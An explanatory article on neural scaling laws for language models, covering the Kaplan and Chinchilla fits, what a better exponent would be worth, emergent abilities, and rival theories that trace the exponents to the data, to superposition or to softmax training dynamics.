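# Theories of why neural scaling laws hold, and what they could do for AI capabilities

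## What a scaling law says and what a better exponent would be worth

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula for how a neural network's error falls as its parameters, training data and computation increase. The best-known examples describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The error of these models follows a power law, meaning that each doubling of a resource removes the same fraction of the error that more of that resource could eliminate. Because the pattern holds over many orders of magnitude, developers can forecast the results of a large training run from much smaller ones. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* gives the example of GPT-4, whose performance OpenAI predicted from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of its computation. Researchers found these laws by training many networks and fitting curves to the results, and there are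 now several rival theories of why the curves have this shape.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was 1 in 100. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text, measured in nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

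N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. D is the number of training tokens, and C, the training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that C ≈ 6ND. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^23 operations.

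### The formula

The version in widest use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = L0 + A/N^a + B/D^b

L0 is the irreducible loss, the loss per token that even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. The term A/N^a is the added loss from finite size, since a network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor however long it trains. The term B/D^b is the added loss from stopping training after a finite number of tokens, D. The exponents a and b determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow, and the coefficients A and B set their scale.

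An optimization error spoiled the original estimates of these constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published figure and obtained

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

For the model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.081 and the data penalty is 0.075, for a total loss of about 1.97. Theories of scaling are about how these two penalties shrink, and together they make up only 8% of the total.

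Even a small remaining reducible loss may matter. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) interpreted the irreducible loss as an estimate of the data's entropy, or inherent randomness, and the reducible loss as a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. They also took models trained to generate images and trained them further to classify images. Classification kept improving as a power law in model size even where the generative loss had flattened out near its floor.

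Subtracting the irreducible loss also makes the power law visible. Suppose the reducible loss is k/C^g, where k is the coefficient and g the exponent. Taking logarithms gives

log(L − L0) = log k − g log C,

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent is the steepness of the line and the coefficient sets its height. A plot of the total loss bends instead, because the curve levels off as it approaches L0.

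The exponents for parameters and data determine the exponent for compute. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, and the split that minimizes loss is called compute-optimal. If a and b are both 1/3, N and D each grow as the square root of C under this split, and each penalty falls as C^(-1/6). *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the general exponent as ab/(a + b). This is 0.178 with the corrected constants and about 0.155 with the original ones, so 1/6, or about 0.167, is a fair round figure for current practice.

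### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers (the type of network behind most large language models) with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. These exponents are far lower than the later ones, partly because the fits had no irreducible term, so they describe the total loss, which falls more slowly than its reducible part.

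This work recommended using most new compute to train larger models. Parameters should grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, so with ten times the compute, a model should be about 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this approach in building several very large models, many of them trained on about 300 billion tokens each.

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the exercise with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should both grow roughly as C^0.5. A tenfold increase in compute would then call for a little over three times as much of each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as the earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, an exam-style test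 covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

The corrected formula gives Gopher a size penalty of only 0.050 but a data penalty of 0.132. Chinchilla has a larger size penalty but a much smaller data penalty, and its total loss by the formula is 1.97, against Gopher's 2.00. Despite this small difference in loss, Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on the exam. Pearce and Song traced most of the disagreement between the two studies to how Kaplan's group counted parameters in small models.

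Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though many developers now deliberately train on far more. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the ratio minimizes loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more tokens costs more to train than a compute-optimal model with the same loss, but less to run.

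### What a better exponent would buy

A developer could improve a scaling law by lowering its coefficient or raising its exponent, and the benefits differ greatly. If a model family's reducible loss falls as C^(-1/6), halving that loss takes 2^6 = 64 times the compute, and quartering it takes 4^6 = 4,096 times. With an exponent of 1/5 and the same starting point, the same reductions take 2^5 = 32 and 4^5 = 1,024 times the compute, which is half as much for the first and a quarter as much for the second.

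Lowering the coefficient by about 11% while leaving the exponent at 1/6 also halves the compute needed for the first target. But the saving is still only twofold at the second target and at every target after that.

| Reducible loss falls to | Compute, exponent 1/6 | Compute, exponent 1/5 | Compute, exponent 1/6 with coefficient 11% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| one half | 64× | 32× | 32× |
| one quarter | 4,096× | 1,024× | 2,048× |
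| one tenth | 1,000,000× | 100,000× | 500,000× |

A lower coefficient saves the same multiple of compute at every scale, which moves the line down on a log-log plot. A higher exponent makes the line steeper, so the saving grows with scale and is worth most to whoever trains the largest models.

The exponents in this example come from Liu, who derives 1/6 for current language models from a theory of how they store, process and learn information. On the same theory, the exponent would rise to 1/5 if layers built on the results of earlier layers instead of mostly averaging out one another's errors, as they do now. Liu's most optimistic estimate is 1/2, which would also require a second improvement. Halving the reducible loss would then take 4 times the compute, and quartering it would take 16 times. The estimates of 1/5 and 1/2 are forecasts for hypothetical designs.

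Exponents are hard to judge from small experiments because a design with a better exponent can start with a higher loss. For example, a new architecture with an exponent of 1/5 might have a reducible loss 10% higher than the standard design's at today's budget. It would catch up only after compute had grown about seventeenfold, so a laboratory that compared the two at a single small size would discard the better design. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and choose a method because it wins clearly at small scale. Such a method may have a lower coefficient but the same exponent, or even a worse exponent, in which case its advantage disappears as models grow.

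Part of the gain from switching from Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's grows with scale. If tokens grow only as C^0.27, the data penalty in the corrected formula falls roughly as C^(-0.10), and at large budgets that penalty dominates the reducible loss. With the balanced split, the reducible loss falls as C^(-0.178), even with the same network and text. A poor allocation can therefore give a worse exponent than a and b allow, and the balanced split corrects that. Improving the exponent further means changing a or b, and for that it would help to know what determines them.

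### What the loss leaves out

People care about what a model can do, but the loss measures that only indirectly. It is an average over many tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any given skill, so a model could suddenly learn arithmetic and the loss would barely change.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how the test is scored. If an answer is ten tokens long and counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time scores about 11%, and one that gets each right 95% of the time scores about 60%. Steady improvement per token then produces a sharp rise in the test score. A finer-grained score removes some of these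 jumps, but others remain.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such jumps within training runs in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a set of openly available models with copies saved at many points in training, and compared ten runs with different random starting values at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a simple task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the ability appeared abruptly and at a different moment in each run. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, but all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. Each jump coincided with the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into the model saved just before the jump recovered most of the ability. This is good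 evidence that learning the patterns causes the jumps on a handful of simple tasks in small models, but it is less certain whether complex skills in much larger models arise in the same way.

The order in which language models learn skills is more consistent than the exact timing, and neither can be read from the loss curve alone. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late, and the rank correlation between any two models' orderings averaged 0.81.

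Predicting test scores from loss has a mixed record. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, was too noisy to extrapolate or showed no trend. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher overall but did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

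The loss can still be a useful guide. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when they have equal loss, even if their sizes, architectures and training settings differ. It may be hard to know in advance which abilities come with a given loss, but two models that reach it tend to share them. The comparison is much less reliable when the training data differ. In the 2025 study, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better for a question-answering test.

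If a new architecture or training method improves the exponent while the data stay the same, models should therefore reach the same abilities with less compute. When the improvement comes from changing the data, the abilities need to be tested separately. A small model may also learn a particular skill of a large one without matching its loss on all text, because loss does not fully determine abilities.

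Could an explanation of these laws help researchers raise the exponents, or give small models the abilities of large ones? If so, should safety researchers who find such an explanation publish it? The mathematician Daniel Murfet has raised the concern that it might speed up AI development as well as help people understand and align the models.

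## Theories in which the training data sets the exponent

In one family of theories, the exponents a and b come from the training data. Text and images contain structure that ranges from large to small and from common to rare, and a network with more parameters or more examples can capture a little more of it. The exponent then reflects how quickly the remaining structure diminishes. The theories differ on what this structure is, and so on what a developer would have to change to get a steeper curve.

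### The dimension of the data

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, but hardly any list of 3,072 numbers looks like a photograph. Real photographs differ from one another in far fewer ways, such as the position of an object or the direction of the light. They therefore lie near a surface, called a manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that a trained network finds such a surface and uses additional parameters to divide it into smaller pieces.

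Their exponent comes from counting the pieces. Cut a cube with d dimensions into N small cubes with sides of length s. Halving s multiplies the number of cubes by 2^d, so s shrinks only as N^(-1/d). Now let the network fit a separate linear function in each small cube. This is a fair picture of networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, because such networks compute functions made of linear pieces. A linear function misses a smooth target by an amount proportional to s^2. Both squared error and the loss of a language model grow as the square of a small miss, so the reducible loss is proportional to s^4:

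L − L0 ∝ N^(-4/d),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With d = 8 the parameter exponent is 0.5, and with d = 40 it is 0.1. Strictly, 4/d is a lower limit, because a target with a simple structure is easier to learn than its dimension suggests.

To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan had to measure d without using the exponent. They treated each input's activations in the last hidden layer, the numbers from which a network computes its output, as a point, and compared its distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional cloud of points these two distances are nearly equal, so their ratio gives an estimate of d. They first trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate randomly initialized "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. The measured dimension was close to 4 divided by the exponent. When the teacher was the sum of one function of three inputs and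 another function of six different inputs, the exponent matched a dimension of six rather than nine, as the theory predicts if the student learns the two functions separately. Simple image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, also fitted the formula well.

Language fits the theory much less well. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but the activations of a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had more than 90. The exponent is therefore above the theory's lower limit, but not close to it. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 is a better comparison because it describes the reducible loss, and it implies fewer than 12 dimensions. Measurements above about 20 dimensions are also unreliable and usually too low. Tokens from a single passage gave a dimension of only about 7, so text may not have the same dimension at every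 scale.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data. If D training examples are scattered over a d-dimensional surface, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(-1/d). The examples take the place of the small cubes, and the data exponent is again about 4/d. Bahri and colleagues call this scaling resolution-limited. It occurs when either parameters or data are scarce and the other is plentiful, and the scarce resource determines how finely the network can resolve the surface.

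Loss follows a different law when the plentiful resource is increased. If a small network has far more examples than parameters, its loss is already close to the best that a network of its size can reach. The small remaining difference comes from the random choice of training examples, and it falls as 1/D because the variance from that choice does. Widening a network on a small, fixed dataset gives the same law, with width in place of D. In this variance-limited regime the exponent is 1 for any smooth loss, whatever the data, and Bahri and colleagues measured values close to 1 across several architectures, datasets and loss functions. The steep slope is of little use to a developer because the loss is only approaching a floor set by the scarce resource.

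Bahri and colleagues also tested how changes to the data and the networks affected the resolution-limited exponent. Merging the 100 categories of an image dataset into broader ones left the exponent about the same, but adding random noise to the images changed it strongly. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the inputs than on what the network has to predict about them. Wider networks had larger exponents up to a critical width, while depth mattered less. The relation between exponent and dimension was less clear on real image datasets than with artificial teachers. These experiments give stronger support to the general claim that the exponent depends on the data than to the formula 4/d.

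The manifold theory implies that a network with a lower-dimensional representation of the same data would have a steeper scaling curve. Bahri and colleagues suggested that automated searches for new architectures could target the exponent and the dimension. But Sharma and Kaplan pointed out that transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language network, have very similar exponents. On their interpretation, the dataset and the task largely determine the dimension, which would leave architecture designers little room to lower it.

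### Skills and facts of unequal frequency

The manifold theory assumes that a network can fill in the space between examples. Much of what a language model needs to know doesn't allow this, since the capital of France is no help in working out the capital of Mongolia. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that can only memorize. Each example consists of an item and its label. The learner answers correctly if the item has occurred in training and fails if it hasn't. If item k has frequency p_k, the expected error after D examples is

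Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^D,

which adds up, over all items, the chance that an item comes next and has never come before.

The shape of this learning curve depends only on the frequencies. If there are K equally common items, the error falls exponentially, roughly as e^(-D/K). If each item is rarer than the one before by a constant factor, the error falls as 1/D. Power laws with exponents as small as those of real networks appear when the frequencies themselves follow a power law, as word frequencies do (Zipf's law). Hutter conjectured that exponents below 1/2 require data of unbounded complexity, in which there are always rarer items left to learn.

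Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this into a theory of neural networks. They supposed that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a rule of grammar or a procedure for adding numbers, and a network either has it or lacks it. In their theory, networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) treats this result as the same as Hutter's, with quanta in place of memorized items.

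Suppose that quantum k helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^(-(a+1)), and that learning it lowers the loss on those predictions by a fixed amount. A network that has learned the n most common quanta is left with a reducible loss proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

Σ_{k>n} k^(-(a+1)) ≈ n^(-a)/a.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the reducible loss falls as N^(-a), so the parameter exponent is a.

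For data, suppose the network learns a quantum only after encountering it some fixed number of times, τ. The rarest quantum it can learn from D examples is the nth, where D × n^(-(a+1)) is about τ, so n grows only as D^(1/(a+1)). The reducible loss, n^(-a), then scales as D^(-a/(a+1)), so the data exponent is a/(a+1). This is always smaller than the parameter exponent, a, because most additional text repeats common skills. If a is 0.25, the data exponent is 0.2.

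The theory also explains how abilities can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, since the loss curve averages over many small jumps. Michaud and colleagues showed this with an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to say whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd or an even number of ones. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss followed a power law. However, the theory's formulas for the exponents were only approximate, even though the data satisfied its main assumption by construction. The predicted exponent for loss against training steps was 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45, because the rarer subtasks took fewer steps than expected. The data exponent was also well above the predicted a/(a+1)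 for small values of a.

The evidence is weaker for language. Across six Pythia models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, though Michaud and colleagues left out a seventh, larger model that didn't fit the trend. This exponent implies that the frequency of quanta should fall with their rank to the power −1.08. To look for quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly and with confidence, and grouped together tokens whose predictions responded to similar changes in the model's parameters. Many of the groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with a power of about −1.24, with an uncertainty that Michaud and colleagues put at 0.2 or more. A range from −1.04 to −1.44 is compatible with any parameter exponent between 0.04 and 0.44, so the agreement is very weak evidence for the theory. On the artificial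 problem, where the true power was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

Predictions of most tokens in real text also improved gradually over several model sizes. The theory can explain this if most predictions use many quanta, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also treated the quanta as independent, although some skills must build on others, which can change the shape of the curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes an artificial language in which each symbol expands into others by one of m rules, through L levels. The learning curve is S-shaped and is steepest at a dataset size proportional to m^L.

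The predicted gap between the two exponents offers another possible test. Michaud and colleagues found the published exponents from many studies too inconsistent to show whether the prediction holds, though Hoffmann's original values were slightly closer to it than to equal exponents. The corrected values remove that support, because an a of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.258, well below the corrected value of 0.366.

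*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives the same two formulas from quantitative linguistics. In its model, a text is a series of statements about numbered facts, some of which come up far more often than others. New facts keep appearing, but ever more slowly, so D tokens mention about D^h different facts, where h = 1/(a+1). Heaps' law describes the same kind of growth in vocabulary. Each new fact adds information that the earlier text didn't contain, so the text's total unpredictability, beyond a constant amount per token, also grows as D^h. This is Hilberg's hypothesis. Per token, the extra unpredictability shrinks as D^(h−1), which gives a data exponent of 1 − h and a parameter exponent of (1 − h)/h.

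Researchers have estimated h at about 0.8 in languages of very different types by compressing texts of up to billions of tokens. The data exponent should then be 0.2 and the parameter exponent 0.25. Kaplan's values were less than half as large. Dębowski doubts that a theory of text alone can account for the wide spread of published exponents. For text in general, without the picture of numbered facts, Dębowski's theorem gives only upper limits. Under its assumptions, no model can have a data exponent above 1 − h or a parameter exponent above (1 − h)/h. The corrected Chinchilla values exceed these limits if h is 0.8.

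If the quanta theory is right, a developer can improve the data exponent by changing the mix of skills in the training set. Most tokens in ordinary text exercise skills that the network already has. If a developer could select examples so that each of the n most useful quanta occurred exactly τ times, learning n quanta would take only nτ examples. The data exponent would then rise from a/(a+1) to a, or from 0.2 to 0.25 with Dębowski's estimate. Data pruning, the removal of redundant examples from a training set, is a practical attempt at something similar. The parameter exponent would not change, since each quantum would still take up the same space.

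### The spectrum of the data

A third group of theories is based on models simple enough to solve exactly. In a linear model or a kernel model, the features that describe each input are fixed, and training only sets each feature's weight in the output. Very wide networks behave like this when trained with small learning rates.

Data vary a great deal along some directions, or combinations of features, and hardly at all along others. The spectrum of a dataset is the list of these variances, sorted from largest to smallest. In many image and language datasets, the variance in position j is roughly proportional to j^(-(1+r)) for some positive r. A model with N features can capture about N directions. If the right answer depends equally on all directions, the remaining error is the sum of the variances from position N onwards, which is proportional to N^(-r). The quanta theory uses the same sum,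 with skills in place of directions. D training examples likewise determine about D directions, so the exponents for parameters and data are equal. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this equality for random-feature models on images of handwritten digits. They also connected the spectrum to the dimension d of the data manifold. Smoothness on the manifold forces the spectrum to fall at a minimum rate, and r is typically inversely proportional to d, so for these models the spectrum and manifold theories describe the same mechanism.

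Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solved such a model with the number of features, the number of examples and the complexity of the data all finite. Data without a power-law spectrum gave no scaling law. A power-law spectrum in the raw inputs was not enough, because photographs made up of 3,072 numbers can vary in only 3,072 directions, and a linear model soon uses them up. Passing the inputs through nonlinear features, as a neural network does, extends the same power law well beyond that point. The best policy was to increase parameters and data in equal proportion, which agrees with the Chinchilla result. Maloney and colleagues calculated the exact optimum instead of simulating training, so their results don't cover how much compute training takes.

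In the same solution, if the data come from a finite number of hidden variables, the loss stops following the power law and plateaus once the features or the examples outnumber those variables. The language models of 2022 showed no sign of such a plateau.

Real networks have many layers, and each could distort the spectrum. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) proves that one layer with random weights preserves the exponent, apart from a logarithmic correction. The proof covers data with a Gaussian distribution and units that compute polynomials, and simulations with ReLU units and real photographs gave similar results. The researchers then tracked the spectrum of CIFAR-10 through complete networks. The variances in the original images followed a power law with exponent −1.35. After training, the exponents in the last layer of three networks were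 −1.40, −1.46 and −1.53. Training may therefore steepen the spectrum slightly, but the logarithmic correction from a single layer can produce shifts at least this large.

Designers of optimizers can exploit a known spectrum. Several accelerated training algorithms rely on a power-law spectrum and provably have better exponents in models of this kind, as Paquette and colleagues note. A network could also leave the kernel regime by learning features that suit the task. Bahri and colleagues found that learned features scaled noticeably better than random ones. Feature learning is the main reason to doubt that kernel models describe language models closely.

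### How far back a model can use its context

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to predict a language model's data exponent from measurements of its training text and find that the prediction held. In their theory, the model can use tokens from further back as the dataset grows. A word may depend on the word just before it or on something several sentences back, but the distant dependencies are weaker, and in a small dataset they are lost in statistical noise. The prediction horizon, n*, is the greatest distance at which earlier tokens still help.

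The theory needs two properties of the text. One is how much additional context helps. Let H_n be the conditional entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, which is the loss of an ideal predictor that sees only those n. As n grows, it approaches a limit:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(-γ).

The limit H_∞ plays the part of the irreducible loss L0.

The other property is how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. These correlations can be put in a table that lists, for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, how often the second appears exactly n tokens after the first, minus the frequency expected by chance. The table's largest singular value, which measures the strength of its strongest pattern, falls roughly as n^(-β).

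The exponent follows in three steps:

1. Frequencies that come from counting D tokens have random errors of about D^(-1/2).
2. The strongest correlation at distance n stands out from this noise only if n^(-β) is larger than D^(-1/2), which means that D has to exceed about n^(2β). The horizon therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)).
3. A model that makes good use of everything within its horizon has a loss of about H_n with n = n*. Its reducible loss is proportional to (n*)^(-γ), and so to D^(-γ/(2β)).

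With γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, for example, doubling the horizon takes about 3.4 (2^1.76) times as much data and removes about 20% of the reducible loss.

The third step assumes that the model quickly learns to use the tokens within its horizon. If the loss from using those tokens imperfectly shrinks only as D^(-δ), with δ smaller than γ/(2β), then δ becomes the data exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to happen with kernel methods and shallow networks, which handle the growing number of possible contexts poorly. They checked the assumption for transformers on contexts of up to 12 tokens, and in every case the loss approached its limit faster than D^(-γ/(2β)).

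They measured γ and β on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained transformers from scratch on datasets of increasing size, tuned the training settings for each size, and checked that larger models would not have done better, so only the amount of data limited performance.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
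|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted to the first 5 points of the learning curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted to the first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Fitted to the first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

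The fits agree with the predictions on both collections, without any adjustment to the predictions. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent decreases as the fit includes larger datasets. The theory predicts some flattening once the horizon approaches the model's maximum context length.

A more detailed test used a separate learning curve for each context length n. The theory predicts that these curves should coincide after dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ, and for most models they did. The exception was a model in the style of Meta's LLaMA, trained on TinyStories. Its curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, which would imply a data exponent of about 0.25, yet its actual learning curve was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy.

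The measurements of γ and β involve some judgement. Nobody can count all the possible contexts of a dozen tokens, so γ is estimated from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. This would be circular if the estimate depended on the type of model, but transformers, Mamba (a different architecture) and a method based on counting word sequences gave consistent results. For WikiText, the estimate of γ uses only three context lengths, and the estimate of β uses distances of up to 32 tokens, beyond which the correlations fall at a different rate. The fits also use the total loss, as Kaplan's did, although the formula describes the reducible loss. This makes the results hard to compare with the Chinchilla data exponent of 0.366.

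All these tests involve horizons of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. With the TinyStories value of β, a horizon ten times as long requires about 58 times as much data. It remains unclear whether one pair of exponents holds over such distances, and the change of slope in WikiText is a reason to doubt that it does.

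Choosing text with a larger γ or a smaller β raises the exponent. TinyStories has a larger exponent than WikiText, but learning children's stories faster than an encyclopedia doesn't make a model more capable. Raising the exponent by changing the architecture would be more valuable. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad range of deep networks may belong to one universality class, a group of systems that differ in detail but share the same exponents, so replacing one with another would change only the coefficient. They also raise the possibility of an undiscovered class with larger exponents, whose members could learn long-range structure before the correlations between pairs of tokens can be distinguished from noise. As a precedent, convolutional networks can learn artificial hierarchical data from fewer examples than transformers because they treat a pattern the same way wherever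 it occurs.

Dębowski's upper limit suggests how much such a class could gain. His derivation assumes nothing about correlations, and his limit on the data exponent, 1 − h, is the same quantity as γ. This is because even an ideal predictor with the entire training set as its context would have a reducible loss of H_D − H_∞, which falls as D^(-γ). If the measured decay of entropy continued up to contexts as long as the training set, the data exponent could rise to at most 0.325 on TinyStories and 0.265 on WikiText. At an exponent of 0.265, halving the reducible loss on WikiText would take about 14 times as much data, compared with about 136 times at the predicted exponent of 0.141.

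## Theories in which the network and its loss function set the exponent

A rival family of theories holds that loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. In these theories, the exponents arise because current language models store more features than they have dimensions, convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and use most of their layers for similar work. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) combines these three properties into one formula whose exponents stay the same for a wide range of data, so the text would affect only the coefficients. Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore, both at MIT, also co-wrote most of the papers that the formula is based on.

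### Width: features that overlap

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the network's width, m. Widths reach a few thousand, but a vocabulary can have more than 50,000 tokens, and a model also has to represent many abstract concepts. If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a model could store only m of them. Superposition lets a model store more than m features by allowing their directions to overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others that overlap with it seem slightly active too.

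Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured this effect in a toy model adapted from one by Anthropic. Each input is a list of up to 10,240 features. Only about one feature is active at a time, and some are active much more often than others. The network compresses the list into m numbers and then reconstructs it, and the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. Each feature has a vector of m numbers, and a feature is lost if its vector shrinks to zero.

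The researchers controlled how many features the network stored by changing the weight decay, the part of the training rule that normally shrinks parameters a little at every step. With ordinary weight decay, superposition was weak, and the network stored roughly the m most common features and ignored the rest. As in the quanta theory, its loss was then the total frequency of the features it ignored, and it followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

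Reversing the weight decay, so that it pushed every vector towards length 1, produced strong superposition. The network then stored all the features, and its loss came from the overlaps between their vectors. When feature j is active, it adds an error to the output for feature i about as large as the overlap between their vectors, and the loss includes the square of that error. In m dimensions, the average squared overlap between random directions is 1/m, because the squared components of a unit vector along m perpendicular axes add up to 1. Arranging the vectors carefully can't do much better, because when vectors far outnumber dimensions, the largest overlap is always at least about 1/√m, and its square at least about 1/m.

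The loss is therefore proportional to 1/m. In the experiments, the exponent stayed close to 1 whether the frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law. Making more features active at once raised the loss proportionally but did not change the exponent.

The result fails when feature frequencies are very uneven. Only about m²/2 vectors can all have overlaps this small, and the rarer features beyond that number have to overlap more. When the frequency of feature k was proportional to k^(-α), with α above about 1.5, these rarer features dominated the loss. The exponent was then roughly 2(α−1), so the data determined it again. Liu and colleagues found this rule by experiment and didn't derive it. For tokens in text, α is about 1, which is low enough that the exponent should be 1.

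They then examined four families of openly available language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model's last matrix contains one vector for each token, and the mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. In the Chinchilla experiments, the parameter count N grew as m^2.52, so they converted the parameter exponent of 0.35 into a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

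The overlaps are good evidence that language models use superposition, but the loss exponents are weaker evidence that superposition causes the scaling, because wider models in these families are usually also deeper. The Chinchilla figure is just the known parameter exponent converted to an exponent for width. Liu and colleagues had to assume that the loss from limited depth shrinks at a similar rate in order to attribute the result to width.

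### Training time: predictions that have to become sharp

A language model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With two candidates, one token's score must exceed the other's by 4.6 to get a probability of 0.99, and by 9.2 to get 0.9999. Putting nearly all the probability on one token therefore requires large scores. Training enlarges the scores by following the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters, but the gradient shrinks as the predictions improve.

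*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives an exponent from this slowdown. Suppose the network already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to enlarge its scores, which have typical size z.

1. Inputs with a clear winner add almost nothing to the loss. Nearly all of it comes from close calls, where the top two scores differ by about 1 or less. Enlarging all the scores widens every gap, so the share of close calls shrinks as 1/z, and the reducible loss shrinks with it.
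2. The slope of 1/z is proportional to 1/z², so z grows at a rate proportional to 1/z².
3. It follows that z³ grows in proportion to the training time t. The scores grow as t^(1/3), and the reducible loss falls as t^(-1/3).

Halving the loss therefore takes eight times as much training time t, measured as the sum of the learning rates (step sizes) over all training steps. Developers usually train on each token about once, so t is roughly proportional to D and the data exponent should also be 1/3. The argument doesn't depend on how common different skills or facts are, as long as some inputs are arbitrarily close to a tie.

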